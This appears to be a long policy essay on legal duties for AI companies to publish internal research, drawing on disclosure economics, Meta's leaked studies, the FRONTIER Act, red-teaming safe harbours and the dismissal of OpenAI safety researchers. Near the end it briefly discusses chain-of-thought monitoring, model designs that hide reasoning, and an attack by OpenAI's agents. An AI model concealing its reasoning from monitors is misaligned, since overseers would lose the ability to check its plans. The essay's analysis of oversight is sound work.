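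That condition is hard to meet. The people with the most leverage build the models, while the researcher who wrote the dependence study may be a psychologist whom the company could replace fairly easily. She needs the model builders to know what is in her paper and care about it. To rouse the public, the builders may have to reveal confidential results, and they could risk dismissal if they do. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

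It's also unclear how much the researchers changed. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policy positions ultimately came from what it was seeing in its own technology. Sources close to the companies said that executives had adapted to a political backlash and to scrutiny of safety incidents, and now expected some regulation whatever they did. Curi's examples also concern political donations, bills and negotiations with government, and none involves a company releasing a paper because its researchers insisted.

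Threatening to leave may protect a researcher's work, but leaving can also end that work, because the researcher loses access to the company's data. Brundage left OpenAI partly to have more freedom to publish, but that freedom doesn't include access to OpenAI's logs. Tom Cunningham, the economist whose departure Kwon was addressing, had co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT. He now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR, a research organisation, according to its staff page *Tom Cunningham*.

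Some researchers used their leverage to get their employer to support laws, so they evidently didn't regard their bargaining power as a substitute for outside enforcement.

### How a duty to publish can reduce research

Economists have given defenders a more ambitious argument, on which a legal duty to publish could leave the public knowing less. Imagine a company deciding whether to pay for a study of its product. The study costs 10. Good news would be worth 40 to the company, and bad news would cost it 60 if published. Each is equally likely. If the company can keep bad news to itself and silence costs nothing, the study is worth

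½ × 40 + ½ × 0 − 10 = +10

and the company goes ahead. If it must publish whatever it finds, the study is worth

½ × 40 − ½ × 60 − 10 = −20

and the company doesn't do it. The duty was supposed to bring out the bad news, but now there is no news of either kind.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse the general case. In their model, each firm sells a different product, which does some amount of harm, h. At first nobody knows h, only how likely each value is. A firm can pay to learn its own h, at a cost that differs from firm to firm, and can then prove the figure to buyers. Buyers treat the expected harm as part of the price, so the firm's profit when they believe the harm is h, written π(h), falls as h rises.

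Under a duty to disclose, buyers who hear nothing conclude that the firm hasn't looked, and they assume the average harm, E[h]. Learning the truth is then worth

E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

to the firm, which is its average profit when buyers know the truth, less its profit when they assume the average. Without a duty, the firm discloses only if h is lower than the harm buyers expect from a silent firm. Call that expected harm s, and let f(h) be the probability density of h, meaning how likely the different values are. Learning the truth is now worth

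∫₀ˢ [π(h) − π(s)] f(h) dh

which adds up the extra profit from good news and subtracts nothing for bad news. Polinsky and Shavell show that the second value is always the larger of the two, so more firms investigate when they may keep quiet.

Polinsky and Shavell found that a duty to disclose risks can leave society better or worse off. The duty ensures that buyers learn everything the firms know. But more firms investigate risks when there is no duty, and some discover that their product is safer than people feared, which lets buyers enjoy a product they would otherwise have avoided. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for which effect is larger. The same ambiguity remains if firms are liable only for negligence. If firms must compensate customers for any harm, buyers no longer care about the risk, and the two regimes lead to the same outcome.

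This helps defenders less than it might seem to. They value company research for revealing findings that are unwelcome to the company, but in the model, the freedom to withhold results leads only to more welcome findings being published. The study in the example is worth +10 because the company can bury a bad result. If the company bound itself so firmly that its researchers could always publish, the study would be worth −20, just as it would under a statute. So defenders can't claim that the company's promise will get a study's bad results published and also that the same study is worth funding because the company can withhold them.

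A company can avoid this difficulty by promising publication only for studies it expects to benefit from on balance. Meta said it had no authority to restrict the findings of the 2020 election studies, but it had chosen which project to make that promise for.

Defenders have a better reply, that bad news can be useful even if nobody publishes it. In the model, firms can't make a product safer after learning its risk, but real companies can. Suppose the bad result in the example would let the company make a repair worth 50 to it. The study is then worth +35 to the company if it may keep the result private, and +5 even if it must publish. In the first case, users benefit from research they will never read, but only if the company makes the repair, which they have no way to check.

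The example is also harsher than Polinsky and Shavell's model. In the model, information always has some positive value to the firm, even under a duty to disclose, because buyers already assume average harm and the firm can adjust its price to the true level of harm. A duty therefore stops only the studies that cost more than this value. In the example, publication loses money on average, so there must be another cause. A bad result might bring lawsuits, buyers might have assumed that the product was harmless, or journalists might treat a company that looks for problems more harshly than one that doesn't.

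### Suspicion of silence, and studies required by law

In the first calculation, a company lost nothing by staying silent, but people may read its silence as bad news. If buyers knew that every firm had studied its product, the safest of the silent firms would disclose its findings to distinguish itself from the rest, then the next safest would, until only the worst stayed silent. Polinsky and Shavell explain that this doesn't happen in their model because some silent firms don't know how safe their products are, and a firm with bad news can hide among them.

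Suspicion can therefore lead a company to do more research without publishing more bad results. Suppose the company loses 30 if it stays silent, and outsiders can't tell whether it has done a study. If it does the study, its expected payoff is ½ × 40 − ½ × 30 − 10 = −5. If it doesn't, its payoff is −30, because outsiders suspect it anyway. It will do the study in the hope of a good result that clears its name, but it will still hide a bad one, because it would lose 60 by publishing it.

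If outsiders do know which companies are studying a subject, a company loses nothing by doing no study and still expects to end up at −5 if it does one, so it does none. This is uncomfortable for a company with a well-known team like Anthropic's, because people will notice if the team goes quiet on a subject. They won't notice the same silence from a company that never had such a team. Publicity about what a company is studying can therefore discourage research unless something also makes it awkward to avoid the subject.

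A law could supply that by requiring the company to do the study and publish it. The company could no longer choose not to know, and it would comply as long as it expected to lose more by refusing than the 20 it loses on average by doing the study. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should also make them disclose it.

They doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. They point out that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A statute might likewise order AI companies to study emotional dependence without mentioning memory features, and a company could satisfy it with a questionnaire that nobody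 expects to find anything. The researcher in the example looked in the right place because of what she had learned inside the company. A legal requirement can guarantee that some study takes place, but doing the study well would still require people like her.

### What Meta did after its research leaked

Meta's behaviour after 2021 is some of the best available evidence on whether exposing companies' internal research makes them do less of it. On 14 September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published a story based on internal documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. In Meta's own research, 32% of teenage girls had said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The next day, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote to senior colleagues that he was considering whether to change the company's approach to research on social issues. He observed that Apple "doesn't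 seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them".

The email became public in early 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, and some accounts overstate what Zuckerberg wrote. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) says he asked whether to stop research on mental health harms. *Inspirada pela Apple, Meta avaliou ocultar pesquisas sobre segurança infantil, indicam e-mails* (Exame, 2026) says he suggested hiding results. In the passages The Verge quotes, he asks about changing the approach and says Meta deserved praise for studying these problems.

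His colleagues' replies count partly in the company's favour. Javier Olivan, a vice-president, called continued research "the responsible thing to do", and another executive, David Ginsberg, largely agreed. Guy Rosen, who led the company's work against harmful content, set out options that went as far as disbanding the teams studying sensitive topics and outsourcing the work when necessary. The executives recommended centralising the teams instead. But Olivan also suggested limiting research to areas where Meta could already see some correlation between a problem and the use of its products, which would have made it much harder to discover harms nobody had noticed.

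Former employees say that the research did narrow, and that lawyers did more than advise against collecting sensitive data. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, told US senators that Meta's lawyers had ruled out entire studies because having the knowledge would be "risky" for the company. He said they also edited the results of nearly every report he produced after Haugen's disclosures. He was one of six current and former Meta researchers who gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents. Meta denied that lawyers approved or rejected projects or edited results. According to Savage (2025), another of the former researchers, the company described its lawyers as long-standing partners who advised on legal privilege. She replied that they had prevented some work and obscured the findings of other work.

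Meta also said that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being on its virtual reality platforms since 2022. Sattizahn answered that the whistleblowers had carried out many of these under the restrictions they were complaining about. The figure isn't enough to show who is right, because there is no matching count from before the leak, and the total would count a study even if its researchers avoided asking about harm. Not every halted study is evidence of how Meta reacted to Haugen. The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) reports a court filing that accuses Meta of ending a study with damaging results. Meta says it stopped the study, which began before the leak, because the method was flawed.

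If Sattizahn's account is right, it supports the economists' mechanism, since Meta's lawyers saw knowledge itself as a liability. It is much weaker support for leaving research to the company. No statute had ordered Meta to publish the Instagram findings, and Meta controlled the research throughout, yet its own lawyers narrowed it. Even without a duty to publish, a company may avoid awkward questions because it still faces leaks and lawsuits.

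Zuckerberg also made a version of the economic argument in public. In an October 2021 message, reproduced in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, he promised more research but said he worried about the incentives critics created by attacking companies that study their own effects. Privately, he complained that Meta looked worse than its peers because it studied its own effects more closely. A rule that made only Meta publish would add to that disadvantage. If Apple, YouTube and Snap also had to run and publish comparable studies, Meta would gain much less by copying Apple.

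## The case for publication rights and review required by law

Zuckerberg's complaint about Meta's peers is also an argument for a law, because a company's promise can't bind its competitors. Suppose a chatbot company loses 60 when it publishes a bad finding, including 40 from customers who move to a rival that has published nothing. If the rival has to publish a comparable study and its product turns out equally bad, those customers have little reason to leave, and the loss falls to 20. If the rival's product is safer, they will still leave, but for a good reason.

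Advocates also point out that the people who bear the risk have no say in the company's decision. In the earlier model, the company deciding whether to shelve the dependence study counts lonely users' losses only if those losses lead to cancelled subscriptions, lawsuits or scandal.

A legal duty also survives a change of management. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, compares two American investigative bodies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is protected by statute, has investigated accidents for sixty years. The Cyber Safety Review Board was created by executive order, and its department dissolved it by memo in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of telephone companies. Both were government bodies, so the comparison is weak evidence about companies, but a chief executive can also dissolve an internal body by memo.

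*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for legal mandates. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. Almost a year later, few had done much to keep this promise, and several told the three researchers that they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. The researchers were campaigning for a law and didn't name the companies, but a company would have little reason to say this if it weren't true.

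### What a mandate could require

A law could give researchers a right to publish, as the European Commission proposed for public-sector scientists in December 2026. It could also require companies to publish certain results or admit outside reviewers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require both of developers of the most powerful models. By early September, the bill had been referred to two House committees but had gone no further, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A law could also protect outsiders who test a product without the company's help, as Klyman and colleagues want.

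| Mandate | Who can invoke it | What triggers it | Who settles disputes | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to publish (European proposal, public sector only) | The researcher | A result she wants to publish | National courts | Whatever the court can order |
| Duty to publish (FRONTIER Act) | The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in | Release of a new or substantially changed model | Courts; the Commerce Department may set standards for redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or an injunction |
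| Outside review (FRONTIER Act) | The same attorneys general | A yearly audit; continuing assessment for the largest companies | Courts; the Commerce Department licenses the assessors | The same fines; an assessor can lose its licence |
| Safe harbour (Klyman and colleagues) | The outside tester, as a defence | Good-faith testing under published rules | Courts, after the event | The company's claim against her fails |

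### The right nobody has drafted for company staff

No bill introduced by late 2026 appears to give an AI company's employees a right to publish their research over the employer's objection, and no paper seems to describe such a right in detail. This is surprising, given how much of the debate concerns blocked papers.

Europe has come closest to such a law. In *Promotion of the freedom of scientific research in the EU* (2024), the European Parliament asked the Commission for a law under which researchers could choose their topics, publish, and criticise their own institutions without fear of reprisal. Parliament wanted a broad definition of "researcher", which might include company staff, but it also wanted the law to balance this freedom against competitive advantage and intellectual property. The European Parliament (2026) later called for a separate law on the subject to accompany the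 planned European Research Area Act.

Under the European Commission's proposed European Research Area Act, public-sector researchers could go to national courts if the authorities pressed them to alter or hide results for political, ideological or religious reasons, ABC Color's *Bruselas propone blindar la libertad científica* (2026) reports. Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune un Act privind Spațiul European de Cercetare* reports that the Commission also wants to address economic interference. Member states could adopt stronger guarantees, so a country might in principle extend the right to researchers at companies. Maassen and Palmowski (2026), in *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom*, welcome the proposal but expect it to take a long time to become law, since the Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

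American proposals have the same limit. Grens, in *House Democrats Introduce “Scientific Integrity Act”*, quotes a sponsor who worried about leaders in both government and the private sector suppressing science, but the bill concerned federal scientists. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which LawAI attributes to Senator Chuck Grassley and six colleagues from both parties, would cover company staff, though like other whistleblower laws, it wouldn't make a company release a blocked paper.

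A legislature could fill the gap by starting from the 30-day publication clause in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The researcher would send her dependence study to the company, which would have 30 days to mark confidential passages. An arbitrator would quickly settle disputes over whether the company had marked too much. The statute would override contrary terms in her contract and entitle her to reinstatement and damages if the company punished her. The hardest part would probably be deciding who counts as a researcher. Companies constantly compare versions of a product on different groups of users, and an engineer who runs such comparisons may learn more about dependence than the psychologist does. Covering him would extend the right to a large part of the company, but excluding him would let managers keep findings internal by assigning the research to engineers.

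### What the FRONTIER Act would make companies reveal

The FRONTIER Act instead puts the duty on the company. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report with each new or substantially changed model, including the results of every assessment of catastrophic risk made under the company's safety framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines such a risk as a foreseeable chance that the model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving weapons, crimes committed without human oversight, or loss of control. The dependence study is about slow harm to many people, so the company could withhold it without breaking this law.

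Where the duty applies, the company may still redact trade secrets, its methods of preventing risks, and anything that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But it has to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for five years and send an unredacted copy to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An employee whose findings were redacted would at least know that someone outside the company had received them.

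Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a yearly audit. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company. It could see all the records it reasonably needed, but the company could require the auditor to read them on its premises and could limit the auditor's notes. The audit would check only whether the company had followed its own published framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

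The largest developers, which *Congress moves at tech pace* puts at roughly five, would face a harder test, in which a licensed verifier judges whether their precautions are adequate. Under the bill, the verifier can lose its licence if models it has approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. This makes it risky for the verifier to keep quiet to please the client. But the client still chooses and pays the verifier, so the bill also requires a yearly government report on whether verifiers remain independent. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, called the bill the most complete federal framework of its kind so far.

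Much would depend on the Under Secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that this official would have no appropriated budget, no fixed term and no power to demand documents about an incident beyond what the developer chose to report. The bill also omits the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft, so an employee who knew that a published report was false could lose her job for telling the Under Secretary.

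### Protection for people who test models from outside

Outsiders can learn some things about a chatbot without anyone's permission, but they may lose their accounts for trying. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of seven AI developers and found that the terms of service generally forbade attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, even for research. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Some colleagues avoided the more sensitive subjects as a result, though they acknowledge that their informal sample left out anyone too afraid to do such research at all.

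The proposed remedy has two parts. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith, whether under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, or under the copyright rules against breaking digital locks. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close their accounts, or at least to offer a fair appeal. In return, researchers report what they find and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

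The most important condition is about who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In their existing policies for security researchers, Meta and Anthropic had reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision, so they could withdraw protection from a researcher who had embarrassed them. Longpre and colleagues wanted a decision that the researcher could contest in court. They asked companies to commit to all these conditions voluntarily. This had some effect, as OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft.

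Three months later, Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to make the protection law. They proposed widening the safe harbour for social media research in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would probably not have covered AI services. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated the call and said that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the same 2024 review.

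Legislators haven't taken this up. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review from the security-research project disclose.io, examined ten state measures, four of them already law, and found no safe harbour in any of them or in the FRONTIER Act. Federal protection is also limited. The Justice Department's policy is not to prosecute good-faith security research, but the policy creates no enforceable right, and the copyright exemption is no defence to a hacking claim. The review suggests that the new laws could make matters slightly worse, because a developer with a legal duty to guard against cyberattacks has another reason to block requests that resemble one. It acknowledges that this is an inference and that developers were already blocking such requests.

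A safe harbour would help with only part of the dependence question. A university psychologist could open test accounts, pose as a lonely user for two hours a day and record how the chatbot behaved with the memory feature on, but she couldn't find out whether 20,000 real people got worse.

### Fifteen years of drug-trial results

American clinical trials are a good test of whether a duty to publish works, because so many of them produce results that somebody would rather not publish. Under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007, whoever runs a covered trial of a drug or medical device must list it on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, soon after enrolling the first patient. They must then post the results there, normally within a year of the final measurement of the main outcome. The FDA can fine them more than $10,000 a day if they don't.

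At first, most trials did not report their results on time. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) covered 13,327 trials that had ended by 2012 and probably fell under the Act. Only 13.4% had reported within a year of ending. New regulations clarified the duty in 2017. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, The Lancet, 2020) then found that 40.9% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline and 63.8% had reported at some point. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general reviewed 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health with results due in 2019 and 2020, and found that only about half had reported on time.

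The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the Act passed, and by the end of 2024 it had fined nobody. Even without fines, the legal duty eventually got most results published, but more than a third were still missing. The two large studies used different methods to identify which trials the Act covered, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

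AI companies would probably do better than these averages. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities and other non-government sponsors, and nearly twelve times as high for sponsors with many trials as for those with few. A handful of large AI developers with compliance departments resemble Pfizer much more than they resemble a hospital running its only trial. It's less clear whether they would have the same motive to report, because drug companies will need the FDA's approval for their next product, while most AI companies can release theirs without a regulator's approval.

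The bigger difference is that drug trials are registered in advance. DeVito and colleagues could count missing results because a public list showed which trials had taken place and when their results were due. Nobody keeps such a list of AI companies' internal studies. A registry could have covered the dependence study, because it had 20,000 users, a fixed period and a questionnaire chosen at the start. Registration would also have made it harder to change the outcome or the threshold for significance after seeing the data. But much of what a company learns comes from searching logs it already holds. An analyst can try a dozen searches in a morning, and it's hard to say which of them should have been registered as studies.

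Leading medical journals also applied pressure in 2005, when their editors began refusing papers from unregistered trials. Zarin and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that year that registrations rose 73% between May and October. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* suggests a similar sanction, in which conferences would reject submissions from companies that don't respect academic freedom and keep their staff off programme committees. A company that can publish on its own website might ignore this, but its researchers might not, since many care about their standing with other scientists.

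### Europe's right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets outside researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An applicant must show a national regulator that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. She must also commit to publishing her results free of charge. If she qualifies, the regulator requires the platform to hand over the data.

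Under Article 40, the platform can ask for changes only by claiming that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It can't refuse because it dislikes the question. If it asks for changes, it has to propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. In Meta's 2020 election project, by contrast, the academics had nobody to appeal to when Meta refused their request for network data.

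But the system was slow to start. The Act entered into force in November 2022, and researchers could not use the vetted route until the Commission's detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. It therefore has nothing like the compliance record of drug trials. The evidence on enforcement comes mostly from a simpler duty in the same article, to let qualifying researchers collect data that is already public. In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers. Both actions came more than two years after the duty began to apply to the first large platforms in August 2023, which is a long wait for someone studying chatbots.

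The possible fines are much larger than those in the American examples. A platform can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, so a company with $50 billion in turnover could face a $3 billion fine, more than the $2.5 billion needed to protect the dependence study in the earlier model. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, fines for a single continuing violation would take almost seven years to reach $2.5 billion. An attorney general could get a faster result by asking a court to order publication, because a company can't treat a court order as just another expense.

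Article 40's subject matter is also closer to that of the dependence study. Researchers can request data to study "systemic risks", which under the Act include serious harm to people's mental well-being. But the right covers only designated platforms and search engines, not AI models as such. It also doesn't require the company to release its own paper, so a university team would have to repeat the analysis.

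### When an American law can make a company publish

In the United States, a company can challenge a duty to publish under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate what someone must say. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass this test.

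The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no fee" to add that losing clients might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule because it called for "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the lawyer's own services, was reasonably related to preventing deception, and wasn't unduly burdensome. Later courts have disagreed about how broadly this lenient test applies. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), a federal appeals court applied it to labels showing where meat came from, although there was no deception to correct.

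*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) showed the limits of *Zauderer*. California made licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, post a notice about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice concerned somebody else's services and abortion was a controversial subject. California also made unlicensed centres tell clients that they had no medical licence. This second notice was factual and concerned the centres themselves, but the Court still found it unjustified and too burdensome, partly because advertisements might have to carry it in as many as 13 languages.

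The case closest to AI is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories like hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and on what they did about them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this probably violated the First Amendment, because the law made companies not only publish their existing policies but also reveal their opinions on contested subjects, in categories the state had chosen. California later settled and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

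A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court had blocked a requirement that online businesses assess in writing how their products might harm children. Businesses had to give these assessments to the state's attorney general on request but didn't have to publish them. So a legislature can't avoid the problem just by keeping the reports confidential.

These cases suggest that the wording of a disclosure requirement matters a good deal. Suppose a law required the company to report how questionnaire scores changed among users who spent more than two hours a day with its chatbot. The state would have a fair argument under *Zauderer* because the company would be reporting a number about its own product, though a court might still refuse to extend the exception so far beyond advertising. If the law instead required the company to say whether its chatbot "causes serious psychological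 harm", the company could reply that the state was forcing it to take sides in a scientific dispute. Clinical-trial reporting resembles the first version, since sponsors fill in tables of outcomes and side effects but don't have to state that their drug is dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act's duty to publish risk assessments falls somewhere in between. Companies would report the results of their own assessments against their own thresholds, which is less intrusive than California's list of categories. But the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks behind those assessments, and experts disagree sharply about how likely a catastrophe is. This duty looks like the part of the bill most open to legal challenge. The audits are safer, since an auditor's report is the auditor's speech. Requiring the company to post a summary on its own website is more vulnerable than the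 audits themselves, but Congress could avoid that problem by having the government publish the summary.

A publication right for employees would be easier to defend, because it wouldn't make the company say anything. The company might object that readers would mistake an employee's paper for the company's own view. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint from law schools that had to admit military recruiters, reasoning that people can distinguish speech a school sponsors from speech it is legally required to allow. A statute could also let the company add a disclaimer. Safe harbours compel even less, since they mainly stop companies from suing or banning people.

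The First Amendment alone wouldn't give an employee a right to publish. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably protects commercial AI research, though perhaps less fully than academic work. But they are discussing a government that wants to keep research secret, and the Constitution doesn't stop a private employer from doing so.

If a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's transparency duties, the public could end up worse off than if Congress had done nothing. The bill would also displace state laws on the same subjects, including those of California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the bill does not make this displacement depend on the federal duties surviving. The states could then be barred from requiring the reports even though no federal law required them.

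## How company safeguards have held when findings were unwelcome

The need for legal mandates depends partly on how companies treat unwelcome research without them. Critics and defenders of company safeguards often cite the same companies, and sometimes the same incidents, but disagree about what happened and what it means.

The best-known case involves Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. They said the paper ignored relevant research, while her supporters called the demand censorship. When Gebru set conditions for staying, Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, though she says she never resigned. Mitchell then searched her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell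 in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. The paper was published a month later despite Google's objections.

### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI's economists had no publicly known right to publish over the company's objection. They relied on internal review and their managers' goodwill. Tom Cunningham left the team in September 2025, and in December WIRED reported on his farewell message, in which he described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had left in recent months, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

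WIRED's sources made the more serious allegation that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish bad news about subjects like job losses. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* says that four people told WIRED about the departures. An outside economist who had worked with OpenAI, also anonymous, alleged that it was increasingly publishing work that glorified its own technology. OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits.

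Nobody has publicly identified a paper that OpenAI blocked or a result that it made an author remove. WIRED's reporters saw the internal message in which Jason Kwon responded to Cunningham's complaint, but they learned of Cunningham's message from sources. The claims about unpublished results also come from people they didn't name. There is fairly good evidence that an economist on the team thought the team was drifting into advocacy, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI suppressed any particular finding.

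The reporting line gives the critics some support. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who made his name in political damage control. If the researcher who wrote the dependence study had to satisfy the executive in charge of the company's standing with politicians, she might well soften her draft before he saw it, even if he had never changed anyone's work.

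OpenAI later published *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million American jobs, into those that face a risk of automation and those more likely to grow, reorganise or change little. Publishing a list of the jobs most at risk is hard to reconcile with a ban on the subject or an attempt to hide job losses altogether. But OpenAI's summary stresses that early evidence doesn't show a simple pattern of displacement, and the company filed the paper under "Global Affairs", Lehane's area.

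OpenAI has also started to fund outside research through a programme described in Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses*. Chatterji has said that he expects his own team of about a dozen people to find important questions themselves rather than follow a set agenda, according to Mint's *OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, highlights the skill set needed*. If so, they have the first of the freedoms that the dependence study needed. But his remark doesn't address Cunningham's complaint, which was about what happened to the findings. Perhaps WIRED's sources exaggerated, or the bad publicity made OpenAI more relaxed, but outsiders would need to see the drafts to know.

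### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. This case is better documented than Cunningham's because both sides have spoken on the record, but OpenAI hasn't said what information it thinks the three mishandled.

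The researchers' main concern was the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many AI systems produce before they answer. People can read it to check whether a system is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging developers to preserve people's ability to make these checks, and Wang was a co-author. By the summer of 2026, the researchers feared that new designs would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

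Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni sent it to an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist. Balesni then worked with colleagues on a similar proposal and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then shared a version without company secrets with him.

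The three researchers relied mostly on custom for protection. In their open letter, they say they had raised concerns freely and that OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had posted publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it allowed him to say so.

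On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, in which its security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings held at the same time. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date.

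All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and that OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. In their posts and interviews, they reported hearing different reasons.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
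| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which was investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

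In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that the reasons were probably pretexts because they were weak and differed for each person, even though OpenAI dismissed all three at once. But a leak investigation could easily uncover different violations by different people, and a company might hold the meetings at the same time so that nobody could warn the others. A better point against OpenAI is its spokeswoman's statement to the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account, which leaves the public without a specific reason for her dismissal.

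OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This is a fair reason not to publish the details, but Balesni had invited the company to write to the three of them directly, and a letter telling someone what she did wrong doesn't expose her to anyone else. OpenAI might fear that she would publish the letter or use it in court, though she could then dispute the accusation. Free Press Journal compares the case to that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi, he also said OpenAI had told him explicitly which action he was dismissed for, so people could at least argue about whether it deserved dismissal.

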